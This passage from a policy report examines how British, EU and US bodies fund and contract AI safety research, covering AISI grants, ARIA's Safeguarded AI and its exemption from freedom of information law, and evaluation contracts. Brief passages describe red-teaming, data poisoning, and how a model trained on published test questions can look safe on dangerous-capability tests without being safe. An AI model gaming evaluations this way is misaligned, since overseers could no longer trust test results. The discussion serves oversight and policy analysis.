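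Several of the fund's advisers have ties to companies or grantees. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer pointed out when the fund opened. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Bengio founded LawZero, which won a grant. The advisers guide the fund's general direction, and AISI does not describe them as choosing the grantees. AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review, but it did not explain how it handled Bengio's in its announcement of LawZero's grant.

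Company money probably had little effect on which projects won funding in the first round, at least in OpenAI's case. The risk of influence would be greater in a later round, because the companies would already be donors by then and AISI would want them to give again. AISI also relies on the same companies for access to the models it tests. It could address much of the concern by publishing how much each backer gave, which projects that money supported and whether the backer scored any applications.

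### AISI's earlier grants

AISI ran two smaller schemes before the Alignment Project. The first, the Systemic Safety Grants, funded research on protecting society from AI failures and misuse. The government announced £8.5 million for it in May 2024, including £4 million for a first phase of about 20 projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

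More than 300 applications came in. Over 150 outside reviewers cut them to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose 20 projects to receive grants of up to £200,000 each. Universities, companies and public bodies took part. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is a partner in a project on AI in hazardous industries. A University of Nottingham researcher is designing a system for investigating AI accidents and learning from them. *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists every project and its leaders but not the individual grant amounts.

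The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI safety and security, also paid monthly in arrears. Applicants had to offer research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to UK AISI's *Grants*. This additionality requirement is sensible, but AISI can't easily check whether applicants meet it, and a laboratory with other funding has an incentive to say that its project depends on the grant.

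The Alignment Project's five criteria don't include additionality, meaning whether the research would have happened without the grant. Applicants did have to explain in the budget section why they needed the money and declare any other funding. Their answers give reviewers some evidence of additionality, but comparing the winners with the 41 shortlisted teams that missed out would give more. If most of those teams did the same research with money from elsewhere, the fund added less than its size suggests. AISI has the teams' names, so it could commission this comparison.

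Many of the Alignment Project's first grants could run into 2027 or later, so it is early to look for results. Each team must send AISI a final report, which AISI checks against the agreed outcomes. The guidance includes no commitment to publish these reports. Papers and code count as acceptable results, so some findings should become public, but researchers have less incentive to write papers about approaches that failed. The Systemic Safety projects should have more results by now. When AISI announced them, it expected useful findings within 12 months, but the announcement came too early to show whether the projects produced any.

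### The promised second round

In February 2026 both AISI and the government promised a second round of the Alignment Project that summer. In March the fund still expected to reopen applications in the summer, according to a notice on its web page *Our priority research areas*. By August a notice on the main page, *The Alignment Project*, said AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants and referred researchers to its grants page for news.

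The notice gives no reason. The simplest explanation is that the fund had spent its money. The backers' contributions totalled £27 million in February, and according to the website, the first round used all of it. A second round would have needed new contributions. The £120 million that the government promised AISI in October 2026 could pay for more grants, but AISI must also pay for testing and staff.

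The fund had also lost some of the people who ran it. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons, would move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a non-profit for alignment research, and would continue to advise AISI. The non-profit, Resolution, launched in June 2026 as Sequent. Its founders include Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, and Resolution says more AISI researchers joined them. Neither Irving's post nor Resolution's announcements connect these departures with the second round, so any link is a guess. Still, the sponsor system takes a lot of specialists' time and would be hard to run without them.

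### A larger private grant

In July 2026 Irving and his co-founders announced that Resolution would receive up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving describes the grant as its largest ever for AI safety in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

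The £27 million that 16 public and private backers gave to 60 projects is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution. The private donor's base grant to a single new organisation is three times that, and the full amount is more than four times. It is also about 13 times what Transformer estimated the same donor spent on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Both sums are small compared with the industry's own spending. DIGIT, a technology news site, called the £27 million "a rounding error" beside the trillions going into AI development.

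Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its founders argue that alignment researchers make faster progress when they work closely together. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superhuman AI arrives in a few years, they will have time for only a handful of exchanges. A large organisation can also pay for the security that developers may require before they share their best models. Resolution plans to use AI heavily in its own research, which makes computing power a large expense.

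The case for many small grants is also good. Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, and 60 teams in different fields are less likely to share a blind spot than researchers in one organisation under a single chief scientist. Resolution plans to reduce this risk by giving its research directors wide freedom, and it will pass a small part of the grant to outside groups. It admits it may draw experienced researchers away from other organisations, and it doesn't plan to train people at the start of their careers. The Alignment Project can pay for doctoral students and junior researchers, and it set out to attract people from other disciplines.

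Coefficient Giving took only six weeks from the first conversation to confirm Resolution's grant. AISI's timetable allowed eight to ten weeks from the first deadline to a decision, which is fast for a public funder with more than 800 applications to read, but almost seven months passed between the fund's launch and the announcement of the winners. Resolution has also disclosed how much it will receive and what the conditional part depends on, whereas AISI's announcement gives no amounts for its 60 winners. However, Resolution's disclosure was voluntary, and no legislature can require Coefficient Giving to account for the result.

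### Answers to the five questions

1. Does the legislature vote the amount regularly? Only in part. Parliament votes the budgets from which the British public bodies contributed, but it had no separate vote on the fund and none at all on the private money.
2. Does the funder name the recipients? Yes. AISI published a list of the winners, and CIFAR also gave the amount for each Canadian project. The backers are public too, though most of their contributions are not.
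3. Does it publish the terms? Mostly. The application rules, payment schedule and intellectual property terms are public. The criteria that individual funders may apply are not in the guidance, and limits on publication can vary from project to project.
4. Does anyone publish the results? Researchers may publish papers and code. Their final reports go to AISI, with no commitment to release them.
5. Does a cancellation or refusal leave a public record? To some extent. AISI disclosed how many teams applied and how many it shortlisted, which NSF did not do for its first round, but it doesn't give individual feedback to unsuccessful applicants. The change of plan for the second round appeared as a short notice on the fund's website.

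## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: a funder exempt from freedom of information law

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the public backers of the Alignment Project, is a British agency that funds research with a high risk of failure. It opened in January 2023 and runs its own £59 million AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI. Unlike the AI Security Institute, ARIA does not have to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

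ARIA hires scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs as programme directors, and each designs a programme around an ambitious idea. Reviewers advise on the proposals, but the director can expand, redirect or stop the work once it is under way. Ordinary research councils, by contrast, rely on panels of academics to choose projects. ARIA's approach is modelled on that of DARPA, the US defence research agency.

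ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, writes in the agency's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* (2026) that the Act of Parliament that created ARIA requires it to have a high appetite for risk. ARIA doesn't try to spend its full allowance, because directors may stop projects at any time. Parliament authorised £183.9 million for the year to March 2026, and ARIA spent £152.3 million, about five times as much as the year before.

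### The exemption and the evidence for it

The government explained the exemption in a policy statement in March 2021. ARIA would be small, with little administrative capacity, so ministers wanted to spare it the work of answering freedom of information requests. It would instead publish information on its own initiative. Ministers also wanted to exempt it from the usual public purchasing rules, as part of a wider effort to cut bureaucracy in research. They expected most of ARIA's programmes to fall short of their aims.

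Critics objected to the exemption before the bill became law. The Labour MP John McDonnell complained of a "growing culture of secrecy", according to openDemocracy's *Defence research agency must be subject to Freedom of Information*. Elizabeth Denham, a former Information Commissioner, said the exemption sent a harmful message to everyone in the department responsible for ARIA. Opponents also pointed out that DARPA has to answer freedom of information requests. In December 2021 the House of Lords voted 134 to 126 against removing the exemption.

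The news site openDemocracy had meanwhile asked the business department, which was setting up ARIA, for the evidence behind the policy. The department refused, arguing that officials needed to develop it in private. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, overruled the department in a *Decision notice* (2022) and gave it 35 days to release the material. The Commissioner accepted that the policy was still under discussion when the request arrived, but gave more weight to ARIA's large budget and the public's interest in knowing why the government was treating one public body differently from others. He also saw an "apparent contradiction" in citing DARPA's success while abandoning the openness that applied to DARPA.

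The department had warned that disclosure would discourage frank advice in future. *Looking Behind the Curtain* (2022), by barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, explained that the Commissioner expected ministers and advisers to be more robust than that. After the release, experts told openDemocracy that the documents confirmed the government's case was weak (*Revealed*).

The ruling came in April 2022, two months after the bill became law, so the evidence came too late to inform the Lords vote. The ruling also left the exemption in place. In the ICO's *Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy* (2022), issued the same day, the Commissioner let the department withhold other material about ARIA. In November the ICO did the same for ministers' emails and instant messages about the exemption.

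### A model, a specification and a proof

Safeguarded AI began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad. Developers usually test an AI system on many examples and count the failures. Dalrymple wanted mathematical proofs, which can cover every situation a model of the world allows, including those no tester thought to try.

Suppose an AI system balances supply and demand on an electricity grid. Engineers would first write a mathematical model of the grid, including their uncertainty about the weather and when people will use power. They would then write a safety specification, such as a requirement that the chance of a blackout in any year stay below one in 10,000. Finally, someone would have to prove that the AI system, operating the modelled grid, meets the specification.

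Proofs of this kind are often hard to find but much easier to check. One tool is the Lyapunov function, a number calculated from the state of a system, like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. If the number falls at every step until the system reaches its resting state, the system must settle there. Finding a suitable function for a grid controlled by a neural network may be too hard for a person, so an AI system could search for one. A small, well-understood program would then check the answer, so nobody would need to trust the AI that found it.

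The guarantee applies only to the model. If the engineers leave a kind of storm out of it, the power may fail even if the proof is flawless. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, acknowledges in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting specifications and assumptions right for real systems remains hard.

ARIA originally planned to keep a powerful general-purpose AI inside a secure facility and use it to produce narrower systems, each with a proof of safety. It divided the work into tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to help AI use those tools, and trials in industry. ARIA's list of funded projects, *Safeguarded AI*, includes 22 on the underlying theory alone. Nine teams began work on applications in April 2025, two of them led by Oxford researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first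 AI* (2025). ARIA hoped that successful trials would persuade the world to let powerful AI operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checked such proofs.

### The cancelled £18 million grant

In June 2025 ARIA invited bids for the machine-learning work. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to a single non-profit based in the UK. Companies and universities could take part only by creating a separate non-profit with its own board, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its governance and security standards otherwise. Applicants had to write 30 to 50 pages and show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if they won. ARIA had already offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full bids, but anyone could apply by 1 October.

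ARIA called off the competition close to that deadline. Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview that the agency published on 28 November, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He had told two colleagues that he would more likely than not reject every bid. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked why they didn't just stop. Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved on a call.

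His reason was the speed of AI progress. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, so he thought companies would soon develop many of the abilities he had planned to pay for. If he was right, the grant would have added little to what companies were going to do anyway. Ammann later cited similar evidence: Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program without help, a job that would take human engineers an estimated two to 17 weeks.

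This reasoning is persuasive for the technical work. But ARIA had also wanted the grant to create a new kind of AI organisation, with excellent security and a board whose only duty was to serve humanity. Better commercial models do not create such an organisation, and Dalrymple's explanation covered only the research. The timing was also hard on applicants who had arranged staff and outside funding, although rejecting them all two months later would have wasted more of their time.

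### From power grids to cybersecurity

In 2026 ARIA also changed the applications work. It cancelled a planned second round of funding for AI in physical systems, such as energy networks, in favour of cybersecurity. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because AI with dangerous uses had become openly available sooner than expected. The original plan had assumed that companies might keep such AI from the public, in which case industry would need a safer way to benefit from it. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him.

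Ammann set out the new plan in May 2026 in a revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. She moved the £18 million into the tools, which ARIA will release as open-source software by default. The tools should let many AI agents write models and proofs together, while people examine the specifications and assumptions. Ammann wrote that an early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

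Cybersecurity suits a programme with so little time left, because developers can build and attack software much faster than they can rebuild a power grid. DARPA's HACMS programme also provides a precedent. Its software, which had mathematical proofs of correctness, withstood long attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter that carried people. Such proofs have taken too much human labour to use on large systems, but Ammann expects AI to reduce that labour. Kathleen Fisher, who created HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026.

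By October ARIA had chosen eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. In the first call, ARIA offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building secure software and £2 million to £3 million to a team attacking it, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice, *ARIA*. At those rates the eight projects would cost roughly £20 million to £28 million. A further call is open, with quarterly reviews.

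ARIA promised that the nine application teams could finish their current work and said it might extend the work of a few that had made exceptional progress. It left the existing contracts for tools unchanged. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least seven of the 22 theory projects as "Closed", which could mean either that a project finished on schedule or that ARIA ended it early.

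The programme has kept its name and £59 million budget, but its connection to AI safety has become looser. The original plan was to prove that AI systems were safe, whereas much of the new work uses AI to protect other software, including against attackers who also use AI. The project on containing AI agents is clearly safety research, but the Android project is closer to ordinary computer security. Counting the full £59 million as AI safety spending now requires a broader definition than it did under ARIA's original plan.

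### How much the exemption hides

Although ARIA is exempt from freedom of information law, it publishes a quarterly list of the contracts and grants it has signed above £25,000, usually with the recipient, programme, length and value. It also lists payments above that sum and large changes to existing agreements. One such report, *Procurement Pipeline* (2026), includes a six-month Safeguarded AI grant of £186,017 to Timaeus, a research organisation. The AI Security Institute, which is not exempt, announced the Alignment Project's grants without individual amounts.

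The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, audits ARIA's accounts every year. ARIA's *Reporting and policies* page has a register of outside interests for board members and programme directors, which is important when one director has so much influence over who gets money. Board members and directors must also declare their personal shareholdings to ARIA, which does not publish them.

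The quarterly lists are less useful when a project changes. In April 2026 ARIA raised a contract with HASH, a start-up, from about £820,000 to £6.5 million, according to the next quarter's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026). HASH leads a Safeguarded AI project on the supply of medicines, so this could be one of the promised extensions. But the entry describes the contract only as a "Research Contract Agreement" and doesn't name a programme. Nor do the entries for other increases and most research payments, so an outsider can't add up what Safeguarded AI has spent.

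The exemption came up again in the House of Lords in July 2025. A peer reminded the minister that Labour, by then in government, had voted to remove it while in opposition. The minister, a former member of ARIA's board, had no plans to change the law. According to a transcript of the debate, Westminster Brief's *ARIA* (2025), the minister argued that ARIA was small and already open about its funding, while DARPA belonged to a group of agencies with close to 1,000 staff. The minister added that other countries had failed to copy the American model because they kept their agencies on "too short a leash".

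That last argument is weak, since DARPA has succeeded while answering requests. The concern about workload is more reasonable. ARIA had spent 300 hours in a few months on requests for environmental information alone, and another peer warned that AI could generate 100,000 questions in half an hour. But 300 hours is about eight weeks' work for one person. ARIA had 86 staff in March 2026 and was managing £514 million of research agreements, so it could probably afford someone to answer requests.

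People can request environmental information from ARIA under a separate set of rules. The campaigning news outlet Democracy for Sale used them in August 2024 to ask who had received money from Scoping Our Planet, an ARIA project on climate measurement. ARIA replied that the information was not environmental. The ICO disagreed in a second *Decision notice* (2025) and found that ARIA had missed the legal deadline of 20 working days. By then ARIA had released the values of 11 awards, which totalled more than £5 million, and most of the details of the planned research.

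The result of the case was mixed, though Democracy for Sale called it a victory. The ICO let ARIA withhold technical details of two projects, at the University of St Andrews and Cranfield University, to protect the researchers' commercial interests. ARIA's agreements with the recipients had confidentiality clauses covering know-how, designs and anything the parties developed during the work. Similar clauses could limit what the public learned about Safeguarded AI even if Parliament removed the exemption.

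The environmental rules will rarely help people get information about Safeguarded AI. The ICO accepted a fairly indirect link between climate measurement and the environment, so a request about AI for energy grids might succeed, but one about proofs for phone software would almost certainly fail.

Outsiders therefore have no legal right to see the losing bids for the £18 million grant, the reviewers' scores or the messages in which ARIA's managers decided to cancel the grant. They also have no right to see the signed funding agreements or teams' quarterly progress reports to ARIA. The agency could choose to publish any of these. An agency covered by the Act might also refuse to release some of them, but the person asking could appeal to the Information Commissioner, as openDemocracy did in December 2021. With ARIA, the main alternatives are to ask its parent department for any copies it holds,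 or to persuade a parliamentary committee to question the chief executive.

So the exemption hides little about who receives ARIA's money, but much more about how the agency makes decisions. That matters more at ARIA than at a research council, because a few people can redirect £18 million in a short conversation. Dalrymple's account of that decision was unusually frank, and more informative than the one-word notice on NSF's archived programme, but the public has only ARIA's version of what happened.

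### Technical results so far

In October 2026 ARIA was still building and testing the tools. The theory teams' main joint product is meant to be a dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems will write models, specifications and proofs. The June 2025 timetable scheduled the definition for September 2026 and allowed about another year for the software.

Some of the mathematics is already public. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead two of the theory projects, released a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions. This may let engineers prove that a large system such as a grid is stable by starting with proofs for its parts, when a single proof of the whole would be infeasible. Ammann lists the paper as further reading in the revised thesis, alongside older work and research from outside the programme. She does not identify who funded each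 item, so readers can't use the list to tell which work ARIA paid for.

HASH, one of the application teams, has interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply, built mathematical models of the process and identified promising uses. It is still developing and testing tools with companies, so any savings would come later.

The cybersecurity projects should provide clearer evidence. Their teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will try to break into each system they have verified. A successful attack would reveal a gap in the specification or a false assumption. ARIA could make the results much more useful to other researchers by publishing these failures once the teams have fixed them. Ammann acknowledges, however, that some of the applications may contain sensitive or proprietary material.

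### Answers to the five questions

1. Does the legislature vote the amount regularly? Only as part of a larger total. Parliament approves ARIA's spending limit every year, and ARIA decides how much goes to Safeguarded AI.
2. Does the funder name the recipients? Yes, usually with the value of the award, although it removes the names of individuals who hold contracts. Later increases often appear without the name of the programme.
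3. Does it publish the terms? In part. Calls for proposals set out who can apply, how much they can receive and how ARIA will judge them. The signed agreements are not open to public request.
4. Does anyone publish the results? In part. The tools will be open-source by default and researchers publish papers, but the public has no right to the teams' progress reports.
5. Does a cancellation or refusal leave a public record? A cancellation can. ARIA announced that it had dropped the £18 million grant and explained why, but the losing bids and the reviewers' opinions are beyond the reach of a freedom of information request.

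## Contracts for safety testing in the EU, the UK and the US

A government that buys research specifies the work and usually owns or controls the result, whereas researchers with a grant usually keep what they create. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) hired the consulting firm Deloitte for £950,000 to help with chemistry and biology tests. It ordered questions, marking schemes and answers from human experts, and promised "detailed guidance" on each item. AISI's parent department, DSIT, published these details in an award notice, *AISI ChemBio* (2025), a week after the contract began.

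Governments must usually publish a notice for a large contract. The rules exist mainly to prevent favouritism and to let rival suppliers complain, so the notices give more detail about the purchase than about the research. They also need careful reading, because grants can appear alongside contracts. For instance, DSIT (2025) lists AISI's Challenge Fund on the same website as its contracts, with "GRANT" as the type of procedure.

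### The European AI Office's tender

The EU's AI Act sets transparency and safety rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces them. In July 2025 the office invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

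The AI Office divided the work into six lots that bidders could compete for separately. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) gives the value of each lot.

| Lot | Subject | Value | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, with SecureBio and SaferAI |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million | No public announcement found |
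| 3 | Loss of control over AI | €1.8 million | No public announcement found |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million | Lead unknown; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, with partners |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | No public announcement found |

These values add up to €9.08 million, the total in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A Romanian tender website's copy of the European Commission's call for tenders (2025) gives an estimate of €9.33 million, so the Commission may have raised the budget slightly before bidding opened.

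The first five lots follow much the same plan, according to the European Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. Contractors start by holding workshops with the AI Office to work out how a risk could lead to harm. For cyberattacks, one scenario might be that a criminal gang with little technical skill uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers. The contractor could divide the attack into steps, such as finding a weakness and spreading through the network, and estimate how much a model would help with each. The contractor then sets a threshold, perhaps that beginners using the model succeed as often as trained professionals, and builds a test to show whether a given model crosses it.

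Contractors will also fit existing public tests into this framework, write a standard procedure for assessing risks, and brief the AI Office regularly on new models and incidents. On request, they will run red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. The sixth lot pays for software and cloud computing to test agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser.

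The test results could have legal consequences. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can monitor whether developers comply (Article 89) and evaluate their models (Article 92), and the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability (Article 93). A contractor's test could therefore provide evidence for a Commission decision to take a model off the European market, which is a much more direct use than most grant-funded research has.

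The AI Office wants to do more of this work itself. The European Commission (2026) has advertised for technology specialists to join its staff and develop evaluation tools and benchmarks. For now the Office depends heavily on contractors, and its budget for them is small. Lot 1 pays six organisations a total of at most about €1.8 million over three years, or an average of €100,000 a year each.

### The winners

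The non-profit research group FAR.AI leads the work on Lot 1. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) names all its partners: SecureBio for biological threats, SaferAI for risk modelling, and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. SecureBio (2026) says it will contribute existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones where it finds gaps. It will also give the tests to human experts, so that the AI Office can compare their scores with a model's.

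Lot 5 went to Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The contract runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the Act.

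The other winners are harder to identify. FAR.AI disclosed its red-teaming role on Lot 4 but not who leads the work. The Commission has to publish award notices in the EU's official tender journal, so the missing names should appear there. Neither FAR.AI nor Technopolis gave a price for its contract, and the values in the table are the Commission's estimates from before it received bids.

SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, had complained that AI tenders usually go to "the same standard consultants", who know the paperwork but not the subject. The winners of Lot 1, however, specialise in AI safety.

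### Why the new tests are private

The public can learn who builds at least some of the Commission's tests but not what is in them. The tender notice describes the new evaluation tools as "private to the Commission". Keeping them private makes sense because publishing questions about weapons is dangerous and because a test can lose its value once a developer has seen it.

Language models learn from text on the web, so a published test may become part of the training data. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the problems in a test by reasoning, but has also memorised the answers to half the problems. It gets all of that half right and 40% of the rest, so it scores 70%, which is 30 points more than it would score by reasoning alone.

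Developers want their models to score low on tests of dangerous abilities. A developer could train its model to refuse the published questions, and the model would look safe while still answering the same questions when they are reworded. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because engineers naturally fix the failures they can see.

But secrecy makes the tests harder to check. If the questions are too easy, or the answers are wrong, outside researchers can't find the mistake. If the Commission told a developer to restrict a model, the developer would also want to know whether the test was sound. The Commission could publish the methods, a few sample questions and the overall results, and release old questions after replacing them. This would give away little that a developer could train on.

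Software for secure computation between organisations may help with part of the problem. It could let a government run a secret test on a company's secret model without either side handing its material to the other. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has agreed to do joint research with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes such software. NIST announced the agreement in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

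### British award notices

AISI buys a wide range of research, and DSIT usually publishes the supplier's name and the price. In July 2025 it signed a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK, part of a research non-profit, for research and tests on cyberattacks and autonomous AI. By comparison, the Commission set aside a combined €3.8 million for its lots on cyberattacks and loss of control.

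DSIT's notice, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), is fairly informative. DSIT received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations, and gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%. The contract's value is double DSIT's original estimate of £2.5 million, and the notice gives no reason for the increase.

On the official form, DSIT listed this contract as awarded "without prior publication of a call for competition", which is misleading because it had 18 bidders. DSIT did not need to publish a new call because it had invited bids through an existing government purchasing system for AI suppliers. Using that category to count uncompetitive awards would therefore overstate their number.

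Another £5 million contract has the same label. DSIT chose the American company Prolific, from two bidders, to recruit people for AISI's experiments (DSIT, 2025). AISI planned about 20 uplift studies with an average of 200 participants each for around four hours, or about 16,000 hours in total. It also planned 20 to 40 larger studies of how AI affects its users. A search of titles for AISI's work would miss the notice because its title is "5000000", presumably the price entered in the wrong field.

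Late publication can be a bigger obstacle to tracking this spending. In October 2024 DSIT awarded Smarter Society £2.3 million to run a fund for buying tests from outside researchers (DSIT, 2025). The contract ended in March 2025, but DSIT did not publish the notice until that October. The notice names the fund's administrator but not the researchers who built the tests.

Some prices are also given only as a wide range. A bid-tracking website's copy of DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) lists £298,000 to £900,000 for work by the AI company Faculty on how attackers get past models' safeguards. Other notices appear quickly and give exact prices. DSIT (2026) took about six weeks to publish a £348,959 award to RAND Europe for methods of monitoring the risks of AI in critical infrastructure.

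### Awards without competition

AISI runs the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, and needed an organisation to recruit and pay the report's writers. DSIT awarded the £720,000 contract to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, without asking for other bids. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) explains that ministers had appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair the report, that the writers had to be accountable to him, and that hiring them through Mila, his institute, would link them to him directly. It also cites Mila's technical expertise and its work on the earlier reports.

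The explanation is reasonable, but it means that the ministers' choice of chair also decided who got the contract. But DSIT did publish its plan on 23 April 2025, before making the award on 19 May. According to its second *International Resource* notice (2025), it could not sign until 2 June at the earliest. These delays gave other suppliers time to object.

DSIT gave much less explanation for a smaller award. It paid SaferAI, a French organisation, £63,542.92 to review AISI's methods for assessing risk (DSIT, 2025). DSIT received one bid and justified the award by citing the "absence of competition for technical reasons", without saying what those reasons were. It published the notice on the day the contract began.

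A full competition for £64,000 of work might have cost officials and bidders an unreasonable share of that sum. But AISI was choosing someone to judge its own methods, and a reviewer may hesitate to criticise a client that could hire it again. It would have helped if AISI had explained in a sentence or two why only SaferAI could do the job, and had promised to publish the review.

DSIT used the same legal argument for a much larger contract. It awarded £10.5 million over four years to the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, for a new Centre for AI Measurement. The centre will study how to test AI systems and help companies develop products for checking them. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) refers to a lack of "reasonable alternatives" but does not list the alternatives that officials considered. The laboratory is an obvious choice for research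 on measurement, but £10.5 million is a lot to award on that basis. A month later, DSIT published the contract's performance targets, which include three research outputs a year, in a second *Centre for AI Measurement* notice (2026).

Direct awards were probably harder to avoid when the government began this work in 2023. AISI's predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, needed tests of AI's hacking abilities when few organisations had built any. It paid the security company Trail of Bits £406,100 for a "unique capability", according to DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023).

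A direct award can also lead to more work for the same supplier. In January 2024 DSIT (2024) gave the American company Pattern Labs a contract of £195,434 for cyber evaluations and advice, without competition. By April it had extended the contract and raised its value by half, to £293,151. That September DSIT (2024) chose Pattern Labs again, through a purchasing system for approved suppliers, and paid £459,000 for a full plan of tests for catastrophic misuse. The first contract had given Pattern Labs experience of AISI's needs that a new bidder would lack, though the company may well have been the best choice.

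DSIT (2026) also cited the need to avoid interrupting the work when it gave Avella Security a short contract in June 2026 to continue providing security and programme support to AISI. This argument is hard to dispute when a contract is about to expire, so departments should start planning the next competition well before then.

### Two American programmes

The US government has a looser arrangement for testing chemical and biological risks. In August 2025 NIST chose five suppliers for US CAISI: Battelle, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. Each signed a basic ordering agreement, which sets the terms for any tests US CAISI later orders from them without committing the government to buy anything.

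The five suppliers can receive at most $3 million in total. The agreements run for one year, and NIST can extend them four times. If NIST divided the full amount evenly among the suppliers over five years, each would receive $120,000 a year, enough for perhaps one specialist. US CAISI could also spend the money faster or give most of it to one supplier.

The award notice could easily mislead someone adding up federal spending. A copy of NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) lists Battelle as the contractor and $3 million as the total value. The other four names appear only in the description. A program that collected the main fields would credit Battelle with the whole sum. Finding out what each supplier has earned requires records of the individual orders.

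The early stages of the purchase were more open. NIST published the request for bids, answered suppliers' questions and later changed the description of the work (G2Xchange's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*). NIST has also asked which companies could run open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download) for US CAISI's security tests (MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*). That notice was a market survey and did not offer a contract.

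DARPA has spent more on SABER, a programme to find weaknesses in military AI. DARPA's *SABER* explains that much of the earlier research dealt with natural changes in a system's surroundings. The new programme focuses on deliberate attacks, such as corrupting the data from which a system learns or placing a specially designed pattern on an object so that a camera misidentifies it.

DARPA will combine its contractors into a red team that attacks a self-driving ground vehicle and a drone. The vehicle has ordinary cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The drone has ordinary and thermal cameras. Fooling one sensor may therefore not be enough. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the team will receive different amounts of information about the systems. This should show how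 much an attacker gains from inside knowledge.

SABER is closer to a grant programme than AISI's purchases are, because DARPA described a problem and let bidders propose their own methods. Its open call, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (DARPA, 2025), cites federal rules for both contracts and grants, and DARPA chose contracts for at least three of the winners. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million and BAE Systems $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract for $4 million. The three contracts total $12.6 million, more than four times the ceiling for US CAISI's chemical and biological tests.

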